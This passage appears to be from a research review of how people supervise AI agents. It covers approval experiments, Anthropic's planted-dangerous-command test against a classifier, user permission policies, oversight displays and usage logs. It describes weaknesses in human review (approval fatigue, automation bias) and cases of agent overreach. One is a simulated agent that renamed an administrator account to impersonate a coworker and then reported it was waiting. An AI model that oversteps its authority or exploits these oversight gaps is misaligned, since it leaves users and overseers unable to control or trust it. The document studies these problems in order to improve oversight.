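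In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues report an experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, who developed ideas for real product problems. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot. Individuals with the chatbot performed as well as pairs without it.

In a 2025 working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues analysed 776 participants. Expert judges rated solutions from pairs without AI 0.24 standard deviations higher than those from individuals without AI. Compared with the same baseline, solutions from individuals with AI were rated 0.37 higher and those from pairs with AI 0.39 higher. When people had AI, adding a second person raised average quality very little.

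That may tempt a firm to replace the second person, who might also have been the one to notice mistakes. The experiment doesn't show whether this would be safe, because the judges rated proposals, not the performance of finished products. AI also led technical and commercial staff to propose similar mixtures of ideas from both fields, where they had previously kept closer to their own. This is useful for product development, but it means that people are submitting work outside the field they can best check. The experiment shows that people did better with AI than without it, but it can't establish synergy because it had no condition in which AI worked alone.

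People working with AI don't always do better than they would alone. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial by METR in which 16 developers did 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools for each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

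For a task that takes an hour without AI, this means a developer expected to spend 46 minutes, actually spent 71, and afterwards thought it had taken 48. Part of the extra time went on supervision. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what it wrote. They knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would, and they knew a lot that the AI didn't. The trial measured time rather than attention, and the developers spent some of that time waiting.

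The tools have improved a great deal since early 2025. METR started a second trial in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, while new recruits took 4% less. Both margins of error included no effect. (*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding, treats the returning developers' estimate as roughly unchanged from 2025, but seems to overlook that the earlier estimate was a slowdown and the new one is a saving.) METR called its data "very weak evidence", mainly because of selection. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. If AI helps most on those tasks, the true saving was larger. METR also had trouble measuring the time of developers who ran several agents at once, which is the way of working whose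 burden needs to be measured.

Together, these trials suggest that people do better at creative work with AI than alone, and that AI has gone from hindering experienced developers to probably helping them. None of the trials tested whether a person working with AI did better than the AI would have done alone.

### Better AI and less effort

The earlier calculation about overruling an AI was based on the assumption that the supervisor works as hard with a good AI as with a poor one. Dell'Acqua tested that assumption in a 2022 experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge applicants' mathematical ability from 44 résumés. The applicants had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew the right answers. He gave some recruiters recommendations from an AI and randomly varied its quality.

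Recruiters with the better AI judged the applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to accept the AI's recommendations automatically. Those with the worse AI got better at working with it over time. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of these effects. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular account in which recruiters with the better AI also did worse than those with no AI, but the original paper's abstract compares only the better and worse AI.

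Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model in which people have less reason to make an effort as an AI improves, so the person and the AI together can do worse. For example, the attentive supervisor who corrects 60% of errors and spoils 4% of right answers gets 924 of 1,000 cases right with an AI that is right 90% of the time. Suppose a better AI is right 92% of the time and she relaxes, correcting only 10% of its errors and spoiling 1% of its right answers. Together they get about 919 right.

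The effect can't continue indefinitely, because someone who accepts everything does as well as the AI. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, a supervisor who checks nothing gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, more than the attentive supervisor got with the weaker AI. So the danger is greatest when the AI has improved enough to make people relax but not enough to make up for the errors they stop catching.

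Later research supports the fall in effort more clearly than the fall in combined performance. Ju and Aral cite two more recent studies in which people put in less effort when an AI's predictions were confident. But in the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from AI when it was better at the task than they were than when it was worse. The meta-analysis compares different tasks, and the AI's advantage probably varied much more across them than between Dell'Acqua's two systems. A large improvement in the AI may well make up for the lost effort even if a small one doesn't.

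### What happens to the supervisor's skill

A supervisor who has become less attentive can start checking carefully again, unless she has forgotten how to do the work or never learned it. Bainbridge expected operators to lose skills they seldom used, and Catalini and colleagues expect a shortage of expert checkers because juniors will miss out on practice. Experiments now offer some evidence on both predictions.

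Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied how using AI affects learning. They asked 52 developers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a Python programming library that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant. All of them then took a quiz about the library, without using AI. The developers who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who hadn't. They finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance.

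The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a supervisor of coding agents most needs. Among developers with the assistant, those who asked it to explain things scored much higher than those who had it write the code. But Shen and Tamkin didn't assign people to these ways of working, and developers who ask for explanations may already be more eager to learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a survey of such research, gives the trial's number of participants as 64 and also classes how people used the AI as observed rather than randomised. The trial covered a single library and tested people straight afterwards, so it can't show how much either group would remember after months of work, or whether the developers with AI would catch up.

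The best-known evidence on whether using AI weakens skills that people already have comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not on others. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months after.

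The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. They suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to work without it. But they didn't assign some doctors to use AI and others to carry on as before, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the decline.

Much changed between the study's two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres more capacity for other patients. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors may have hurried, and the study has no record of how long they spent looking. Patients from the waiting list may also have been less likely to have adenomas. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest,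 as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

The colonoscopies with AI give another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. A harder set of patients or a greater workload would have lowered the rates both with and without AI, though perhaps the AI only partly made up for the doctors' loss of skill. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against attributing the decline to AI alone.

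Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

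| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for relevant differences between patients and doctors, and found that neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian study's margin of error runs from a decline of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so the true decline could be nearly as large as the Polish one. The studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may be temporary and disappear once doctors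 stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had probably changed how they looked at the screen rather than lost the ability to recognise an adenoma. An engineer who has become used to agents might then recover her ability to spot mistakes after some weeks of working by hand, but not in the minute before she has to approve a command.

The Norwegian study also has gaps. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. The study had no comparison group that never used AI, so the less experienced doctors' growing practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues mention the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors who had started using AI showed no decline in what they found when working without it.

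Of the nine main studies Sánchez appraises in his review, only the Polish one examines skill after AI use. He classes its result as a signal that needs testing, and concludes that existing studies don't establish how large or lasting any harm from reliance on AI is. His review came out in October 2026 but doesn't take account of the Norwegian results from June. He is the review's only author, and he chose studies for their relevance and doesn't claim to have found every relevant study.

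To find out whether using AI weakens doctors' own skills, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without it. The Polish centres instead varied whether a patient's examination used AI, which is a sensible way to learn whether AI finds more adenomas. But every doctor in the study used AI on some days, so there was no comparison group to show how their skills would have changed without it. A company could test the effect of agents by randomly assigning half of its engineers to delegate their work for six months while the other half write code themselves, then giving both groups the same faulty pull requests to review without AI.

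## Experiments on people checking what agents do

A few researchers have tested how well people check an agent's work. They plant a fault or choose a run that went wrong, then count how many people stop it. The results depend heavily on what people can see and how many harmless requests surround the faulty one.

### One dangerous command among routine requests

In the largest of these experiments, which tested step approval, Anthropic compared people with an automatic classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces that the company's coding agent now sends each action to this classifier instead of asking the user to approve it. The classifier blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.

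In a coding study, 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor worked with an agent in a test environment and answered its permission requests. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

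The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands the testers let through, and that the testers refused 6 the classifier let through. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
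| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the person and the classifier, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is about 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone and 76 points more than the person alone.

People refused 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If the two checks had been independent, people would have refused about 16. So the commands the classifier missed were probably also harder for people to recognise, which makes people less useful as a second check than their overall catch rate suggests.

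Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a person takes three seconds to answer each request. At these rates, a person backing up the classifier spends about 146 hours for each additional dangerous command they stop, which costs about $14,000 at $96 an hour. That might be worth paying to protect a company's main database, but hardly for most other work.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's catch rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, and it supports Turan's assumption that reviewers get worse as requests accumulate. But his simulated reviewer starts by catching everything, while the real testers missed about 83% even early on. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command. If the testers who clicked fastest got through the most requests,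 part of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

The comparison warrants caution. Anthropic published it while promoting the classifier, and the dangerous commands may have resembled those it had built the classifier to block. The comparison doesn't include how often the classifier blocks safe commands, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses the classifier, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, but that doesn't show how many of the blocks were right.

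The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. An engineer who sees a command that would change her own live database has more reason to stop, and she may recognise the database's name. But the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas natural errors often look reasonable, like the edit that put 11 June under the old plan. Her catch rate could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%. Still, only a very large bias could explain a gap of 75 points, so the classifier probably catches more commands of this kind than people working through routine requests.

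Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This makes sense if such reviews are rare and the person sets aside time for them, but much less sense if the change is the sixtieth request they have received that afternoon.

### Rules that users write in advance

People could also answer fewer requests by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, including emails, calendar entries and a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were needed for the user's request. The other seven overreached, for example by buying $12 of travel insurance, deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages.

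One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automatic filter that let eight actions through and escalated ten, including all seven that overreached. A third group wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Automatic filter | Own rules |
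|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest overreaching actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action (confidence interval 8 to 32). It was 14.5 points lower than that of people with the filter, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

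Yan preregistered the study, publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data. He later recruited more people for the own-rules group alone, which weakens the random assignment. But the shortfalls were larger, at 25 and 19 points, among the people he originally assigned at random.

The rules protected people poorly because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask". They then still had to decide during the day whether to allow an action, and they often approved it. Users approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

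In this simulated day, "never" would have been the best rule for private information, because none of the required actions needed it. Ten people chose "never" and 23 chose "ask", which was reasonable because they couldn't have known what the assistant would request. But Yan had also asked people about some of the same actions before the day began. The "ask" rules later sent users 56 overreaching actions for approval that they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

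People who wrote their own rules approved 67% of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40% for people asked to approve each action and 46% for people with the filter. Some of the difference is due to selection, since anyone who wrote a "never" rule didn't see the requests they would have refused. But even counting automatic decisions, 60% of overreaching actions went ahead for people with their own rules, and it isn't clear from the experiment why. People in all three groups felt they had a lot of control, so users' sense of control is a poor guide to how well an arrangement protects them.

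The filter reduced the number of requests by 44% but the time people spent by only 16%. It removed the easy decisions, so the average time per request rose from about 8 seconds to 12. A firm that measures the oversight burden by counting requests will therefore overestimate how much attention a filter saves. The filter also didn't improve protection, but this doesn't refute Turan's argument that fewer requests keep a reviewer fresh, because two minutes of decisions are hardly enough to tire anyone.

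Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Among people who approved every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Yan measured whether people held the assistant to its instructions, which isn't quite the same as catching its errors, and no one lost real money or privacy.

The result still matters for automatic screening, because a filter that refers an action to the user protects her only if she refuses it. When Anthropic's classifier blocks something, the agent usually finds another way to proceed or asks the user. If users had approved 46% of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, only 48% of the dangerous commands would have been stopped. The true share should be much higher, since a clearly dangerous command is easier to refuse than travel insurance. Even so, the calculation suggests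 that some actions should stay blocked whatever the user answers. Anthropic has designed its classifier never to approve sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination.

### Showing what an action would do

A request can also look harmless because the evidence against it appeared several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and asks permission to send it. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

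Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays, with 20 people per display.

| Display | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
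| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last display put the user's original instruction at the top and combined the relevant steps into one statement. In the invoice example, it showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The person had to decide whether that was allowed, and she could open the log entries that supported the statement.

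Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the same facts around the consequence may have reduced forbidden approvals further, but the adjusted difference of about 8 percentage points could easily be chance. The interval ran from 20 points fewer approvals to 4 points more. When the problem depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests whether they saw the log or the consequence statement.

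People took twice as long with the better displays as with the short description, and found them more demanding. The better displays may also have made people refuse more legitimate requests. Refusing legitimate requests matters more outside the experiment, where far fewer than half of an agent's requests are forbidden.

If one request in 1,000 were forbidden and people behaved as they did in this experiment, replacing the short description with the consequence display would prevent one forbidden action in about 3,250 requests. Over those requests, people would spend 15 more hours reading and refuse about 190 more legitimate requests. They would probably refuse less often if they seldom saw a forbidden request, but then they would also miss more of the forbidden ones. So the display seems best suited to a small number of actions that could do serious damage.

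Hossain and colleagues didn't preregister their analysis, and their volunteers weren't professional reviewers. They also tested using the software that traces where each file came from to block actions without human involvement. Across two agents, the number of runs in which an agent carried out a forbidden action fell from 110 of 240 to 13, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell only from 214 of 240 to 206. The tasks were constructed, and the software had a complete and trustworthy record of the agent's actions, which a company's tools may not provide.

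The person's display also depends on this software. If the software fails to trace a file to its source, the statement she reads will be wrong or incomplete, and nobody has tested whether people would notice.

In 8 of 240 test cases, the software reported too little evidence to decide. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a person, who would then see 8 requests instead of 240. Of those 8, 6 were violations. If the research on rare targets applies, the reviewer should be far more alert to those violations than to one among hundreds of harmless requests, but would never see the 7 violations that the software missed. Sending only the undecided cases to a person looks like a good use of human attention, though it still needs to be tested with people.

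### Watching an agent use a website

Some agents operate websites by clicking and typing while their users watch. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied this kind of supervision on websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance or terms hidden in small print. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and oversaw eight others by watching recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent. They could pause a recording, let it continue or abandon the task.

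People avoided the manipulation more often when they oversaw the agent (85% of the time, averaged over the 16 kinds of manipulation) than when they worked alone (72%). Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but the rates they publish show ten improvements, four ties and two declines. Each rate comes from only about 11 people, because the 22 participants were split between the two conditions.

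The comparison doesn't show how much the supervision contributed. Tang and colleagues chose Operator because it had resisted manipulation best when agents worked alone, so some of the improvement may have come from the agent. People also often abandoned a task when the agent did something unexpected, which counted as avoiding the manipulation. Abandoning an imaginary purchase is easy, but someone who really needs the item would have to start again.

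Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention. Several looked only at the product it had selected and missed what the website was doing elsewhere on the page. People said they had not noticed anything manipulative 66% of the time when overseeing the agent and 59% when working alone. Part of their attention went to following the agent instead of judging the website. Thirteen people had to guess why the agent made its choices, and eight described switching back and forth between its written plan and its actions.

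A live display may therefore be of limited use even to someone who watches it carefully. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a related comparison of ways to oversee agents that use computers, in which the choice of method affected how often people encountered problematic actions more than how well they could correct them.

### Judging a finished answer

People who review an agent's work at the end can take their time, but they still have to find any faults. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 participants, using Magentic-UI, a research agent from Microsoft that uses a web browser.

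In the first experiment, people supervised three tasks at once and could correct the agent whenever they liked. Of the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical problems, 16 ended with a wrong result. In a simple case of automation bias, one person ordering food believed the agent's log, which said it had added three items to the basket, although the browser on the same screen showed only two.

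The second study compared three summaries of what the agent had done. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list showing whether the agent had met each of the task's requirements. The size of the difference is uncertain because the tasks weren't evenly balanced between the summaries. People's explanations help account for the difference. Many accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a flowchart draws attention to the process.

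Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each one to the evidence. In the third study, people judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, using this display for four and the usual record for the other four. Their accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the usual record, a difference of two answers in 48.

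Even that small gain came from rejecting fewer right answers, not from catching more wrong ones. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that they rejected two right answers with the old display and none with the new one.

The new display did help people find errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, rating their confidence at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The study was too small to measure these effects precisely. If the increase in confidence is real, it is a serious drawback, because someone who feels sure of an answer has little reason to check it again.

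*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) also argues that making an agent's actions visible doesn't ensure effective oversight. It recommends comparing those actions with the user's "mandate", meaning how she expects the agent to do the task. Before the agent starts, she would see how it interprets the task. In the billing example, that might prompt her to specify which plan applies on 11 June. Afterwards, she would see evidence such as screenshots, which are harder for an agent to get wrong than its own summary.

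### Remedies with and without tests

Automatic screening has the best results of the remedies researchers have tested on agents' actions. In another test for Anthropic, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding runs. After Anthropic improved the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this isn't the miss rate in ordinary use. Yan cites an independent stress test with deliberately ambiguous requests, in which automatic permission systems missed some actions that went beyond what users had authorised.

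However, these classifiers are designed to detect dangerous actions, and much of an agent's bad work isn't dangerous in that sense. A classifier might stop the command that overwrites paid invoices, but it would probably allow an edit that charges a customer $49 instead of $50. Somebody still has to compare the result with the contract to catch that error.

Making people think before they see the agent's answer is one way to encourage such a comparison. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having the supervisor record her own judgement first, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before she approves.

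Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this kind of prompt in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people who received advice from an AI. Making people think first reduced their overreliance on the advice, but they liked the most effective versions least. The experiment did not test agents that make dozens of requests. A one-minute prompt before each of 80 actions would take 80 minutes, and people would probably start clicking through the prompts. Such prompts seem more suitable for approving a plan or a single irreversible step.

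Mitchell and colleagues also propose several changes to how firms organise supervision, but report no tests of them. Their proposals include:

- rotating people between tasks, or dividing long periods of oversight into shifts;
- having people regularly do the underlying work without AI;
- monitoring reviewers for signs of fatigue, such as faster approvals or fewer requests for more information;
- giving reviews to people who don't benefit from approving the work, and removing targets that reward speed.

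Older research found that breaks restore vigilance, which is the main argument for rotating reviewers. But in Anthropic's experiment, even people early in their sessions caught only about 17% of dangerous commands, so rotation alone would probably do little when people approve an agent's actions one step at a time. It may help more with reviewers who start the day reading carefully but become less careful by late afternoon.

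The flight-simulator experiment in which people briefly took a task back from the automation gives some support for practicing without AI. It showed better monitoring within a few sessions, but it didn't show that an engineer keeps her skills by writing code herself one day a week. Firms don't know how much practice would be enough, and practice takes time that the agent was supposed to save.

Fatigue monitoring has a different weakness, which is that the signs of fatigue can have innocent causes. A reviewer may approve requests faster because she has learned what to look for, and may refuse fewer because the agent has improved. Planting known faults, which Mitchell and colleagues also recommend, measures more directly the share of faults she catches. A firm could repeat Anthropic's method with its own reviewers by changing the text of an occasional request without letting the command run.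 As Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, any such record is also workplace surveillance. An employer could use it to judge performance, and reviewers might then concentrate on the planted faults or refuse too many requests.

Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals may affect future agents. Developers often train models on people's ratings, so if tired supervisors approve confident summaries without checking them, training may reward confidence over accuracy. The feedback loop they suggest is plausible, but they don't measure it.

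The experiments can't show whether people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Yan's participants took about 11 minutes and Hossain's about 20, which is too little time to learn an agent's weaknesses.

Some developers and regulators favour graduated autonomy, in which an agent needs fewer approvals as it builds a record of reliable work. This would direct attention to the agents that need it most, but only if the record includes failures the agent didn't report. It also encourages supervisors to become complacent.

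For reversible actions, Yan also suggests letting the agent proceed after a short countdown and allowing the user to cancel or undo the action. This reduces the loss from a mistake instead of relying on a person to catch it beforehand. Being able to restore the overwritten invoices from a backup in five minutes would probably protect the billing company better than a display that raised the engineer's chance of refusing the command from 14% to 25%. She would still have to notice the damage before customers acted on the wrong invoices, and a backup cannot recall an email the agent has already sent.

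## Records of how deployed agents and their output are supervised

Records of real use cover months of work by people who have something to lose when an agent goes wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends judging oversight by what people detect, how well they intervene, how much time and mental effort this takes, and whether they recover from failures. Logs show when a person pressed a button but provide little evidence on these measures.

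### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two kinds of record. The first is sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which the company can follow from start to finish. The second is a sample of about a million tool calls, which are single actions such as editing a file, from agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't link these calls into sessions.

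In Claude Code, a turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds over several months, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. Someone who gives an agent 40 instructions a working day would see a turn that long about once every five weeks.

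People also supervised differently as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced people. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by monitoring it and stepping in when needed instead of approving each action.

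The technology news site The Decoder took the same figures to mean that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit, since the rate nearly doubled but rose by only four interruptions per hundred turns. Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found that a typical session has about four turns. At these rates, a new user interrupts about once in five sessions and an experienced user about once in three.

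### Are experienced users watching?

Interruptions could become more common even if people stopped the agent less often overall. An engineer who approves individual actions can stop the agent by refusing its next request, but after switching approval off, she can only interrupt. If five actions in a turn need approval and she refuses 3% of requests, the average rate Anthropic later reported, she refuses at least one request in about 14% of turns. With interruptions in another 5% or so, she steps in on nearly a fifth of turns. If she then switches approval off and interrupts 9% of turns, she steps in about half as often.

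Anthropic mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's default settings steer new users towards approving each action. Selection may also affect the curves, which cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February averaged about five a day, and people who tried the agent and gave up aren't in that group.

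The two trends may come from different people. Users who still approve actions by hand may do most of the interrupting, while those who have turned on automatic approval may rarely watch. The published interruption rates combine both groups. Separate rates for sessions with and without automatic approval would be a much better test of whether people who stop approving actions keep watching.

People also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching mistakes. Claude, the model behind the agent, sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by apparent cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent or give it missing context in about 3% of turns.

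An agent that gets stuck may have done damage much earlier. Wang and colleagues describe a simulated company in which an agent had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor who interrupted because the agent had stalled would have been right, but the agent would already have renamed the account.

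The number of interventions alone can't show how well people supervise an agent, because a rise can be read as active monitoring and a fall as a better agent. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people get better results with less effort, which is plausible. But judging how well they supervised the agent would require a count of the occasions when someone should have intervened.

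The study of 400,000 sessions offers some evidence that knowledgeable people steer agents better. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task, regardless of their job. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions without any code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

Experts also delegated more. Each of their instructions set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Experts set off more actions in every kind of work and at every level of task value. But after adjustment for kind of work, task value, month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the five-point scale added only 9%, which implies that experts set off about 40% more actions than novices, down from 140% before adjustment.

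These results are weaker evidence about monitoring than they seem. The model rated people as more expert partly because they corrected the agent or asked it to verify things, so some of the link between expertise and good supervision comes from how expertise was rated. The ratings also concern knowledge of the subject, which isn't the same as having used the agent 750 times. Some experienced users must be watching the agent, because they interrupt it, but the records don't show how many mistakes they miss.

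Anthropic estimates that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. For example, an engineer might decide that the billing program should count each day once and leave the agent to decide which plan 11 June belongs to.

The agent also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of these stops, 35% offered the user a choice between approaches and 11% asked for approval. The stops let the supervisor see where the agent is unsure with little effort, but Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. If it misread the contract but was confident in its reading, it would not ask about it.

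### Less human involvement in complex work

Among agents that other companies had built, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks such as writing a compiler. Tool calls on the complex tasks were therefore about two and a half times as likely to have no visible human involvement. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because experienced users may bring more of the complex tasks.

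Claude made these judgements from the context of each tool call. When staff checked a sample, the calls it had classified as involving no person were nearly always classified correctly, but it sometimes classified a call as involving a person when none was, for instance when an agent was processing a customer's message. The percentages are therefore upper bounds on the human involvement visible in the records. A company may also review the finished work in a system that Anthropic can't see. A person who typed the original request counts as involved even if they never look at the result.

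Only 0.8% of tool calls in the same sample appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, which suggests that few actions might need a person's approval beforehand. If that rate applied to the billing agent's 80 actions, the engineer would on average have less than one irreversible action to approve. But the 0.8% is also a model's estimate. And because the sample counts actions, long coding jobs with many small file edits make up a large part of it. An agent that issues refunds all day would have a far higher share of irreversible actions.

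### What users approve and what they allow in advance

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, and argued that many users must be approving by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't show how many of the decisions were right, just as the rate at which doctors override warnings doesn't show how often they were right to do so. The claim that users approve by reflex rests mainly on the company's experiment with 1,053 testers, who refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

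Refusing a request also doesn't usually avert a danger. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and users catch 13.6% of those. With a refusal rate of 3%, fewer than one refusal in 200 would stop a dangerous command. In the other cases, the user presumably wants the agent to do something differently or prefers to do the task herself.

Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans more critically than individual requests. Users see a plan once, in ordinary language, before the agent has done work that a rejection would waste. However, many rejections may be requests for changes, and people who ask for a plan have probably chosen to spend time on it. Plan approval also doesn't necessarily lead to more refusals in total. At these rates, a session with one plan and 80 permission requests would have an average of 0.39 rejected plans and 2.4 refused requests.

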